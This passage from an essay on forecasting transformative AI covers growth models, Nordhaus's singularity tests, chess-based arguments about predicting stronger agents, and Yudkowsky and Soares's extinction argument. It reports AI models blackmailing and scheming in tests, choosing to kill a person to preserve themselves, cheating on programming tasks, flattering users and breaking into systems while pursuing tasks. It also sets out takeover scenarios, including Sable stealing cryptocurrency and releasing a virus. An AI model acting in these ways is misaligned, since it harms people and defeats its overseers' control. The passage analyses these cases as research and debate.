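The term δ covers steady gains or losses that do not depend on the economy's size, such as wear on buildings. The term ε is a random shock at every instant, which Roodman models with methods that financial economists use for prices. Because of these shocks, each run of the equation produces a different history. In some runs plagues and wars hold the economy back, and in others an early invention sets off a boom. One simulated economy explodes by 3000 BC, while others have not exploded by AD 5000. Roodman chose the constants that made the actual historical record most probable, then simulated 10,000 futures starting from 2019.

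He had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but avoidable. Instead, the median date for the explosion was 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance of no explosion was about 1 in 10^69. That figure assumes the equation is correct, and the chance that the equation is wrong is far larger.

Roodman himself found signs of error in his model. When he fitted the equation to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. The next two data points were also unusually high, and all four since 1990 were low. Chance alone would have mixed the high and low points. For output to become infinite in 2047, an economy of 2019's size should have been growing by about 6.5 percent a year, but it was growing by less than 4. With the actual growth rate, the same B and no random shocks, the explosion moves to the late 2060s.

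Roodman takes the result seriously anyway because ordinary economic theory can produce it. An economy might start with one unit each of technology, labor, capital and skills, and produce one unit of output. Investment then doubles all four inputs. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. If people keep investing the same share, they can now add 4 units to each input instead of 1. The inputs triple to 6, output rises ninefold to 36, and another round raises it to 1,764.

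Standard growth models avoid predicting infinite output in a finite time because they assume that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the society becomes. Robert Solow, who won a Nobel Prize for the best known of them, joked that it is one thing for a quantity to pass any bound eventually and another to do so "before Christmas". Roodman replies that these models produce steady growth only because economists assume it. Still, US output per person has grown by a fairly steady 1.7 percent a year since 1820, and Roodman concedes that this pattern isn't necessarily temporary just because it lacks a simple explanation.

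In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a commenter argued that models of early growth naturally stop working at some point, and that the reason in this case is known: above a certain income, people stopped having more children as they grew richer. Tom Davidson, Roodman's colleague, accepted this explanation but argued that AI could make growth accelerate again. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) wrote that growth accelerated for as long as more output led to more people, who then had more ideas, until smaller families broke this loop. If AI can replace workers, more output can again buy more of them, in the form of machines. He defined explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year and found no good economic reason to rule it out before 2100. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, still publishes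 the argument. It depends on whether AI can replace workers, which economic history cannot settle.

Roodman reads the infinity as a sign of instability. Inventions take time to spread, which alone is enough to keep output finite, though it could still become huge. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the economy took off as before, then exhausted them and collapsed. That run was only a demonstration, but it shows that the feedback that produces an explosion can also produce a crash. He concludes that stable models of long-term development are unrealistic and that humanity has a wide range of possible futures. The equation therefore doesn't forecast a catastrophe, but it makes the assumption of steady growth look less safe.

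### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel Prize, asked what economic statistics would look like if a singularity were approaching, then checked the actual data for those signs. His answer depends on how easily information can substitute for labor, energy and materials. Computing has become very cheap, but people "cannot eat the electronic output", and factories still need all three.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, producers can easily replace a scarce input with a cheap one, and the cheap input takes a growing share of income. If it is below 1, the scarce input becomes a bottleneck. Suppose the elasticity is one half and capital starts with a third of all income. With output Y, capital K and labor L all starting at 1, the equation is:

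1/Y = (1/3)/K + (2/3)/L

If capital becomes infinite and labor stays the same, output rises to 1.5, so unlimited computers would make the economy only 50 percent bigger.

Nordhaus simulated the opposite case, with an elasticity of 1.25 and technology that makes capital 10 percent more productive every year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Capital ended up with almost all income, yet wages were rising by 200 percent a year by year 80, because workers received a tiny share of an enormous total income. In his model the growth rate itself rises exponentially but never becomes infinite, so he, like Kurzweil, needed a threshold, and he defined the singularity as the time when growth passes 20 percent a year.

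Nordhaus devised six tests and applied them to US data, most of it running to about 2015. He published the final version as *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates the exercise every month in *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026). It keeps three of his tests, which it tracks with five measures, and adds seven measures of its own. The table compares his 2017 results with Stanford's from July 2026.

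| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labor | Ambiguous: elasticity close to 1 | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rises | No: it peaked in the 1950s | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, but a century or so from the threshold | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | Dropped: the ratio might fall instead |
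| Information's share of capital rises | Yes, but over a century from the threshold | Mild to strong evidence |
| Statistics miss rapid productivity growth | No | Dropped for now as too hard to measure |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. In his simulation, growth took off when capital's share of income reached 80 percent. The actual share was rising by about half a percentage point a year, and at that pace it would not reach 80 percent until about 2100.

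Two of Stanford's 12 measures show strong evidence of a transformation, four show mild evidence and six are neutral. The lab sees "no decisive evidence" overall. Even the strong results are weaker than they sound, because the lab compares each measure with its level in 2010, so a trend that merely continues can count as strong evidence. Both of these trends were already rising before modern AI. Output and productivity, which would have to accelerate in any economic singularity, have not done so.

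*Are we approaching the singularity*, a reply to Nordhaus on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted that the tests count against a singularity soon. From such economic arguments alone, it put the chance of one by 2100 below 50 percent. But it doubted Nordhaus's assumption that physical capital would keep growing slowly, and noted that a singularity would be one of the most important facts about the future even if it were a century away.

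Nordhaus expected the approach of a singularity to "flash warning signals", giving people time to prepare. He differs most from Hanson on this point. In Nordhaus's simulation, the share of capital climbs for decades before growth takes off, while in Hanson's the new growth mode is hardly noticeable until the year it arrives. If Hanson is right, Nordhaus's tests offer little reassurance today. Nordhaus thought a singularity was distant, but he warned that rivals would soon copy any superintelligence and that a single unethical designer could set off an arms race.

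### Bottlenecks and demand in 2025 and 2026

Predictions of AI's effect on growth range from modest to extreme. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) collects many of them. Goldman Sachs economists expected AI to add 1.5 percentage points a year, and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek expected 2.8. In *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, the White House (2026) predicted "profound economic transformation" in a chapter that also praises the president's AI policy. Elon Musk has forecast double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and said triple-digit growth was possible in about five years.

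The Foundation for American Innovation fitted a simple statistical model to US growth since late 2020 to see what growth rates would help tell such forecasts apart. A single quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10 percent would fall outside the model's 99 percent range and be real evidence of a new era. A quarter at 5 percent, roughly what an OpenAI employee known as Roon has predicted for 2027, would not be such evidence, because the economy already grows that fast sometimes.

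The Australian economist John Quiggin thinks he answered these arguments two decades ago. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) reprints his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, with a subtitle comparing superhuman AI to fusion power as something always 20 years away. The comparison is unfair to Kurzweil, who has kept the same date since 1999, but the review has aged better. It argued that progress was rapid in computing and slow almost everywhere else. Quiggin could download shelves of books in minutes, but Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's time. Americans were spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and nothing in recent biotechnology had matched penicillin or the Pill. So far, the productivity figures support his argument.

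Quiggin directs readers to his review's discussion of Moore's Law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, and the elasticity of demand. Demand matters because cheaper computing can raise economy-wide growth only if people buy enough more of it to keep its share of spending from falling. Nordhaus found that, across 89 categories of American consumption going back to 1929, the goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed growth in total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology was a partial exception, since its share rose as its prices fell.

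AI looks like a much bigger exception. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American spending on AI computing grew by over 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by over 2,000 percent a year. This implies that the price of a given amount of AI work fell by almost 90 percent a year. Spending rose as the price fell, as happens when demand is elastic. But part of that money went on research and training, which companies pay for in the hope of future customers, and it is too early to tell how much those customers will buy.

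Bottlenecks may be harder to escape. Economists who model growth driven by capital usually find that it takes off only if capital can easily replace labor. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models a way around this, in which companies collect data as they operate and the data improve their machines at each task. Labor can be a bottleneck at any given moment, because the economy needs many different tasks and machines do some of them badly. But data do not wear out, so the machines keep improving until they can take over the tasks where labor was the bottleneck. Output in the model then becomes infinite in finite time, even if each extra piece of data helps much less than the last. This result depends on data eventually improving machines at every essential task. Nordhaus's list of human work included reading bedtime stories and choosing presidential candidates, and people may not want machines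 to do those however good they become.

Some economists doubt that growth is even exponential. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found that total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital, rises by roughly equal amounts rather than equal percentages across countries and periods. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, its growth rate falls from 2 percent to 1 percent by the time it reaches 200. In the earlier equation for the growth of knowledge, this corresponds to a φ of 0. Exponential growth requires a φ of 1, and Roodman's estimate for total output corresponds to 1.55.

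These results can both be right, because Roodman's covers twelve thousand years in which population and technology drove each other upward, and productivity is only one part of output. But the modern record offers little support for extending an acceleration into the near future, so the case for explosive growth now depends on AI causing a break from that record.

*Equations of Motion for an Economy* (2026) proposes a test of whether AI will speed up growth. Electrification, computers and the internet made capital cheaper to install, but they did not make a dollar's worth of capital more productive. If AI made new capital 1 percent more productive per dollar each year, growth would nearly double within about 13 years, the typical lifetime of capital. A graph of capital's productivity in official US statistics would also curve upward. It has not done so in 75 years of data, and if AI is going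 to change that, the curve should be visible by about 2040.

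## Predicting that a chess program will win without predicting its moves

Kurzweil, Hanson and Roodman made their forecasts by extending past trends. In 1998, Bostrom had proposed working out what a superintelligence would value and assuming that it would achieve its goals. Chess is the usual example of how such a forecast could succeed. A beginner playing a champion has little idea what the champion's next move will be but can be confident that the champion will win. If people can predict what superhuman machines will achieve in the same way, strong unpredictability is false.

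### Why nobody can predict every move of a stronger player

Deep Blue, an IBM chess program, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A beginner who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as the program by choosing the move it would make in each position. Beginners cannot play that well, so they cannot always predict its moves.

Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves. The article *Vingean uncertainty* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of ideas about AI, says they had to give up that ability in order to build a program that played chess better than they did. They still knew it would choose moves that led toward winning.

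Vingean uncertainty is being unsure what a more capable agent will do but confident of the result it will reach. As the agent's advantage grows, an observer becomes less sure of its moves and more sure of the result. According to Arbital, people can therefore know something about minds smarter than their own. The name comes from Vinge, who once submitted a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence. Editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

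The argument applies only to games that people cannot play perfectly. Anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so even a superintelligence could only draw against a person who knew the strategy.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, gave the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't tell which way he will turn at the next intersection, but you know the car will end up at the airport, and you don't need to know where the trip starts. An astronomer predicts a planet's position by working forward from where it is now, whereas you can skip the steps because you know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well and knows the city.

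A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that there is nothing strange about this, because the same is true of a thermostat. If you set it to 20°C, you can predict next week's room temperature but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather. So unknown actions can lead to a known result without any superior intelligence. In the chess case, the ignorance is harder to remedy. A map would let the passenger predict most of the turns, but the beginner can already see the whole board and still can't predict the moves.

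### What a rating gap predicts

Yudkowsky also asked what it means to believe that Kasparov is better than an ordinary grandmaster, if you would guess the same next move for both. His answer was that you expect different results. Chess players have a formula for this, based on Elo ratings, which are numbers calculated from a player's past results. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, then

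expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, so an expected score is not quite the same as a chance of winning.

| Rating gap | Calculation | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's expected points in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/(1 + 1) | 0.50 | 50 |
| 400 | 1/(1 + 0.1) | 0.91 | 9 |
| 800 | 1/(1 + 0.01) | 0.99 | 1 |

Every 400 points of rating difference multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. The last row is close to a real case. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives the chess program Stockfish a rating of about 3,700 and lists the human record, set by Magnus Carlsen, as 2,882. The formula predicts the result of such a match without any information about the moves.

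Upsets still happen. ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) describes a young Thai player's win over the elite grandmaster Andrey Esipenko. If Esipenko was rated 2,700, roughly the threshold for a "super-grandmaster", the Elo formula predicts that his opponent would score about one point in every 130 games. The formula is unreliable for very large rating gaps. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used it to estimate an amateur's chance of beating Stockfish at one in 1.3 million, then guessed that the true chance was about that of stumbling on a bug in the program.

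The larger limitation is that ratings come from games already played, and without that record a forecast of the winner is a guess about ability. In March 2016, while Google DeepMind's AlphaGo was winning its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky wrote that its games could look evenly matched to human players even though the program was going to win. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added a note to the post, *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016), saying that the loss had at least partly invalidated it.

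### A strong player and a random one

An unpredictable player is not necessarily dangerous. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. In each position, you assign a probability to each legal move Deep Blue could make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Your predictions for the next move are therefore the same for both programs, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and do much better against RandomBlue.

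The difference builds up over a game. Suppose you give Deep Blue's actual move a probability of 62.5 percent every time. This would be very good guessing, as it is how often the top prediction of the program described in Yosha Chess' *Oracle* matched the players' moves in the 2023 world championship. In a game of 40 moves, RandomBlue would choose differently about 15 times, and match Deep Blue on every move only about once in 150 million games. Some of those 15 moves might be harmless, but a single blunder can lose a game.

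A surprising move from Deep Blue is also a reason to lower your estimate of your chances of winning, because the program has probably found something you missed, while the same move from RandomBlue is a reason to raise it, because the move is probably a blunder. Someone who could trace the consequences of every move would not need to treat the two surprises differently, because they could tell from the position who was winning.

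### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned the argument about the beginner into a formal claim about superintelligence. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, sets out to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of such a system, even if they know its goals. He argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
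2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The third step is the weakest, because a person might reach the same decisions by a method that takes little intelligence. For example, someone can predict all of Deep Blue's moves by running a second copy of it, without understanding any of them. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says only that people cannot predict a stronger program's moves "without machine aid", a condition that Yampolskiy's proof lacks.

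A commenter on the Arbital article pointed out that a person could do Deep Blue's calculations by hand. The person would eventually make the same decisions, yet few people would call the two equally intelligent. Yampolskiy could reply that a prediction has to arrive before the event, and that the person, like Sullivan's old computer chip, would finish too late. That reply would defend his proof against the hand calculation, but not against a second copy of the program that runs fast enough to predict the moves in time.

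A second copy of a superintelligence would be less useful than a second copy of Deep Blue. Its owners would have to show it exactly the situation the original would face, and they would have another superintelligence to control.

The proof also rules out less than its title suggests, because it refutes only the idea that someone can predict all of the machine's decisions. A person could predict 99 decisions out of 100 without contradicting the proof, since the machine's superiority might lie in the one they missed. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance at predicting a superintelligence's actions, and that they may be able to predict an overall outcome "with some statistical certainty". He says that Deep Blue's developers could predict only that it would try to win, and that it did win.

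The proof therefore leaves open what a superintelligence would want, whether it would succeed, and what would happen to people. Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, but that doesn't follow from the proof alone. The programmer of a correctly written chess program doesn't know which legal move it will make, but can be certain that it will never make an illegal one. Yampolskiy also gives a better reason for his conclusion, which is that most ways of reaching a goal have bad side effects. Unlike a chess player, who cares only about the result, the passenger on the way to the airport also cares whether the driver hits a cyclist.

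### Playing without a queen

A strong player's advantage can disappear if the sides start with unequal forces. titotal, whose rating was about 1,100, played Stockfish 14 at full strength after removing some of its pieces.

| Removed from Stockfish's side | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| Knight | Lost every game |
| Rook | Won about 2 percent |
| Two bishops | Won about 50 percent |
| Queen | Won about 90 percent |

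With an extra queen, titotal mostly avoided blunders and traded pieces. By the usual point values, titotal began with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30 percent. Trading off the knights and bishops made it 27 points against 18, a lead of 50 percent, and left Stockfish fewer pieces to set traps with. By the Elo formula, the queen was worth about 2,800 rating points, which is the gap of roughly 2,450 between the players plus another 380 for winning nine games out of ten.

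titotal concluded that people might defeat a much more intelligent AI if they caught it early, while they still controlled the armies and its electricity supply. The experiment cannot show how large an advantage they would need, as titotal acknowledges.

Later matches suggest that the advantage might have to be much larger than titotal's games imply. Stockfish normally looks for the best move against an opponent who makes no mistakes, which is a poor way to recover from a lost position against an amateur. Programmers have since adapted another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces and to keep positions complicated until the human makes a mistake. The Spectator's *Man and machine* reports that one version played without a knight and beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, 14–2 in fast online games. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy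 with Leela* that Nakamura also lost 9.5–4.5 to a version without a rook.

Nakamura had only a few minutes for each game. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a slower contest where the humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played quickly on home computers. Playing without a rook, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2,166. The organizers estimate that a human would need a rating of about 2,400 to break even at that handicap. In fast games, people need to be nearly as strong to break even when Leela plays without its queen, although titotal, with a rating of 1,100, had won easily with an extra queen.

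A big enough handicap still outweighs skill, and Leela lost five games. But the value of a queen depended heavily on which program was playing without it, and people learned that by playing thousands of games. They have had no such practice against a superintelligence. An advantage also helps only people who can use it. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, thinks an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. One of titotal's readers added that a hostile AI would hide until it was sure of winning, so people might not know that the conflict had begun.

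### Pinball, weather and the limits of any agent

A superintelligence might also fail because the world is too unstable for anyone to predict. In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow exponentially. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argues that chaos theory can prove some predictions impossible for any intelligence.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example with three round bumpers and a ball that rolls without friction. Suppose the ball hits a bumper of radius R a small distance e from the expected point. The surface there is tilted by at least e/R relative to the surface at the expected point. Reflection doubles this angle, so after the ball travels the distance L to the next bumper, the error is at least 2L/R times e. If R is 2 centimeters and L is 5 centimeters, every bounce multiplies the error by at least 5.

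An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ meters, therefore grows to 2.4 centimeters after 12 bounces. That is more than a bumper's radius, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next bumper. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball much more precisely than an atom's width. Even if it didn't, measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces.

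Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, find a similar limit in weather forecasting. More than about ten days ahead, simulations predict the weather less accurately than historical averages do. Heninger and Johnson suspect that parts of human behavior are chaotic too, which would make people harder to manipulate. But they accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course is not.

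In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, critics accepted the mathematics but objected that it doesn't limit how well anyone can play pinball. One commenter said experts can keep a ball in play for days. Heninger had explained that skilled players catch the ball on the flippers, aim it up ramps that return it to them, and avoid the chaotic part of the table. He took this as evidence that chaos limits skill, but his critics thought it showed that skilled players can get around chaos.

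The critics also pointed out that quick corrections can replace long forecasts. The plasma in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, but fast control systems can hold it in place without predicting its motion far ahead. Anyone who cared only about the pinball score could also open the machine and change it. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos would apply equally to humans, who nevertheless plan successfully in the same unpredictable world.

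The critics are right about high scores, but some goals are out of reach. If the goal is for a pinball to hit the left bumper on its twentieth bounce, and nobody may touch anything after launch, a superintelligence would do no better than a child. Chaos makes success unpredictable when the result depends on tiny details and the agent cannot step in, but it matters much less when the agent can keep correcting its course.

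### When the rules are open

A finished chess game is a win, a loss or a draw, so a forecaster can list all the possible results in advance. In the wider world, the list may be incomplete. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind, and so cannot say clearly what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice within the game, but the novice can still be sure that it won't physically knock the board over.

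In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent uses facts that people don't know, and they would not recognize its strategy as a good one even if they saw it. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the eleventh century looking at a drawing of an air conditioner. They might understand a plan to cool a house with river water, but would not know why the air conditioner should work.

A program that is worse than people overall can still surprise them by searching options they never consider, so a surprising strategy isn't always a sign of greater ability.

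Yudkowsky answers the objection that chess has closed rules by arguing that every game takes place in the real world. He imagines a tic-tac-toe program that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. If the more capable side can also find more of these options, open rules make it more likely to succeed.

But they also make the result harder to describe. An eleventh-century householder could have predicted that a modern engineer would manage to cool the house, but not that chemicals leaking from air conditioners would damage the ozone layer. People can know that an agent will reach its goal and still know little about what else will happen.

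### Knowing the goal

A forecaster can still predict the result if they know what the agent is trying to achieve and that it can achieve it, given its resources, its opponents and the limits of physics. The chess forecast fails if either piece of knowledge is missing. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that someone has bribed Kasparov to lose, and he still gets the result he wants 99 percent of the time. An onlooker who doesn't know whether he was bribed can be 99 percent sure that he will get the result he wants, but only 50 percent sure that he will win.

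People may be able to infer an agent's goal from its past actions. If those actions all led to the same kind of result, people can expect later ones to do so too. This worked for AlphaGo and Deep Blue, whose makers had also chosen the goal. It works less well if the agent has a reason to hide its goal, or if new abilities let it pursue something it could not pursue before.

Forecasters can also look for results that many goals have in common. In an example from Arbital, people find a huge alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could guess that it was built to move energy efficiently without knowing what the energy was for. Almost any ambitious goal requires energy and materials, and researchers call this overlap instrumental convergence. It lets people predict some of what an agent will do without knowing its final goal.

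This is the only one of these methods that can be applied to a superintelligence without a record of its past behavior or knowledge that its makers succeeded in giving it a particular goal. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares rely on it when they forecast human extinction. To support that forecast, they have to show that machines with very different goals would all leave people no way to survive, not just that the machines would all need resources.

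## Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast of human extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for their forecast of human extinction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers published in September 2025. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their central claim, which segyges quotes in *Counting arguments and AI*, is that if any group builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die.

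The forecast is conditional and sets no date. It would not be wrong if people survived because nobody built such a machine, which is the outcome Yudkowsky and Soares hope to achieve through an international ban. They do not claim to know how the deaths would happen, so they begin by explaining why an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to it.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares call a forecast a hard call if it depends on details that nobody can work out in advance, and an easy call if nearly all possible paths lead to the same result. Quirk quotes their two main examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* Nobody knows which numbers a lottery player will pick or which will come up, but the player will almost certainly lose. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after the cube lands in hot water, but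 it will melt.

A lottery in which players choose six numbers out of 49 has 13,983,816 possible tickets, and only one wins the jackpot. A forecaster doesn't know the winning numbers but does know how many tickets there are and that each is equally likely to win. People can also predict that ice will melt because they have seen it happen many times. Nobody has a comparable count of the goals a superintelligence might have, or any experience of one.

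Yudkowsky and Soares's other easy calls include that Stockfish will beat you at chess and that future chess programs would not throw away their queens, which someone could have predicted in 1975. Another of their easy calls failed. Anyone would have expected Vesna Vulović to die when her plane crashed in 1972, but she survived, and they mention her near the end as a ray of hope. These examples show that easy calls exist, but not how often people who feel sure they have found one are right.

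Yudkowsky had earlier called a similar idea an "antiprediction". In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, he antipredicts that aliens will have no sense of humor. The claim is less specific than it sounds, because he means only that a mind from somewhere in the vast range of possible minds will probably fall outside the small region that contains humor. He used the same reasoning to argue that an AI might go from below human ability to above it in less than a week. A week contains about 10⁴⁹ Planck intervals, which are extremely short units of time, and he saw nothing special about the timescale on which humans live. But the number of Planck intervals in a week is not evidence of how long AI research takes. An antiprediction depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities, which is the problem that Nielsen's definition raised in 1998.

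The second part of the book is a story about one way an AI, called Sable, could kill everyone. Scott Alexander summarizes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. A company runs Sable on all its chips to solve mathematics problems, and Sable finds a way to pass its plans on to the version that the company sells. Copies of Sable steal cryptocurrency, rent computers and release a virus that feels like a light cold but, a month later, gives people an average of twelve cancers. People then give Sable enormous computing power to search for cures, until Sable no longer needs people.

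*Resources for Part II*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the Sable scenario "isn't a prediction". Each step may be plausible, but the whole path is improbable because it has so many steps. For example, if a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole story has about an 11 percent chance of happening. Quirk worries that readers who find fault with the Sable scenario will think they have answered the main argument.

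### The argument in four premises

The main argument also appears in MIRI's *The Problem*, a long statement of the institute's position. It has four premises:

1. Developers train AI by adjusting it until its outputs score well, and a superintelligence made this way will have goals that nobody chose.
2. Most such goals, if a superintelligence pursues them, leave no place for people.
3. A superintelligence will be able to gain the means to pursue its goals, whatever people do to stop it.
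4. People will get no second attempt, because the first serious failure will kill them.

The argument assumes that a superintelligence will have goals, by which MIRI means only that it will keep changing the world toward a particular outcome, whether or not it has feelings or desires. The chess program Stockfish has the goal of winning in this sense, because it switches to another plan when an opponent blocks the first. Long tasks in an unpredictable world require the same persistence, and companies are trying to build it into their products. MIRI expects a persistent AI to treat people who want to shut it down or change its goals as obstacles.

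All four premises include predictions, but they differ in how soon anyone can check them. The first concerns training methods companies use now, so researchers can look for unintended goals in today's systems. The second and third describe a machine that does not exist. The fourth combines the fact that nobody recovers from extinction with a prediction that lessons from weaker systems will not be enough.

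MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments act aggressively. To support that confidence, all four premises must be very secure. If each has a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 66 percent. For that chance to reach 90 percent, each premise would need a chance of about 97.4 percent.

### Goals that nobody chose

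A modern AI contains hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights. During training, a program calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the chance of a correct output, then adjusts all the weights slightly to raise that chance. After a huge number of these steps the system performs well, but no engineer has written its goals, and none can identify them by reading the weights. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore describe AI as grown rather than crafted.

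Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, but it did not make that their main goal. It gave them hunger, a sex drive and a taste for sweet and fatty food, which served the purpose well enough until better technology let people invent ice cream and contraception. An observer two million years ago could hardly have predicted either invention, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's goals to diverge in the same way from what it was trained to do once it has new options.

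Yudkowsky and Soares imagine Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users talking. Alexander describes four versions of what it might do as a superintelligence. In the simplest, it keeps people in cages and makes them chat with delight. With a minor complication, it prefers artificial partners, so it kills the people. With a larger one, it prefers meaningless strings of characters that trigger its measure of engagement more strongly than conversation does. In the last version, it prefers angry partners, for no reason anyone could have foreseen. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a real AI to have many complications of different sizes.

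In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work at the AI company Mechanize, argue that evolution is the wrong comparison for AI training. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds very little of the information in an adult brain and nothing that a person learns during life. Training adjusts every weight directly. They think training is closer to the way a person learns, and the results of that learning are often predictable. For example, children who grow up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will reliably come to think so too.

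This is a good reason to expect training to control an AI more tightly than evolution controlled people. MIRI accepts that training is much less random than natural selection, but argues that both tend to find simple solutions that work well enough and then build on them. The lending example is also less reassuring than it looks, because medieval merchants who grew up with that rule found many ways to charge interest under other names. They had learned the rule without always adopting its purpose.

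In the book's online appendix, which Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of incident as evidence from real systems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed in tests, and several companies' models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a scenario Anthropic invented. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". ChatGPT became extremely flattering to its users after an update. Finally, they list chatbots that drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

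Yudkowsky and Soares think these cases are just what one would expect if AI has alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism are all distinctly human, and also rare in AI systems. Their objection barely weakens the first premise, since a goal can be both human and unintended. It matters more for the second, because a machine with roughly human motives might want people to exist.

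Programs probably cheat and chatbots probably flatter because training rewarded them for passing tests and pleasing users. If so, the developers got what they trained for but had measured the wrong thing. MIRI distinguishes this problem of choosing the right target from the problem of making an AI adopt it. MIRI considers the second problem more fundamental, but cheating and flattery are mainly evidence of the first.

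The evidence from 2026 is similar. In September, Anthropic assessed the four break-ins by its Claude models and judged their behavior misaligned. The models had been told they were in a simulation, gave too little weight to signs that the systems around them were real, and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The incidents fit MIRI's account of a goal-directed system that pushes past obstacles, but people had assigned the goals, so they are weak evidence that strange goals form in secret.

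Most of what AI systems do is friendly and useful, but Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence about the systems' goals, because developers train a model repeatedly until it behaves that way, whatever goals it has acquired. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could use the same reasoning to dismiss anyone's good behavior. A coworker who brings homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office, they say, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

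The comparison works for the coworker because people have met many coworkers and know that very few are poisoners. Nobody has such a record for superintelligent machines, but its absence does not make hidden hostility likely. Yudkowsky and Soares still need a positive reason to expect bad goals, and they rely heavily on the comparison with evolution for it.

Quirk mostly accepts that comparison but doubts that an AI would be creative enough to invent options as new as ice cream. AI's recent results on open mathematical problems make that doubt harder to maintain.

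### Whether most goals leave room for people

MIRI gives three reasons why a superintelligence with unrelated goals would end human life. It could use the matter and energy that people need. It might remove people as potential rivals, since they could build a second superintelligence with different goals. Or it might ignore them and build so much machinery that waste heat makes the Earth uninhabitable, perhaps within months. MIRI compares people in this third case to crabgrass on a construction site.

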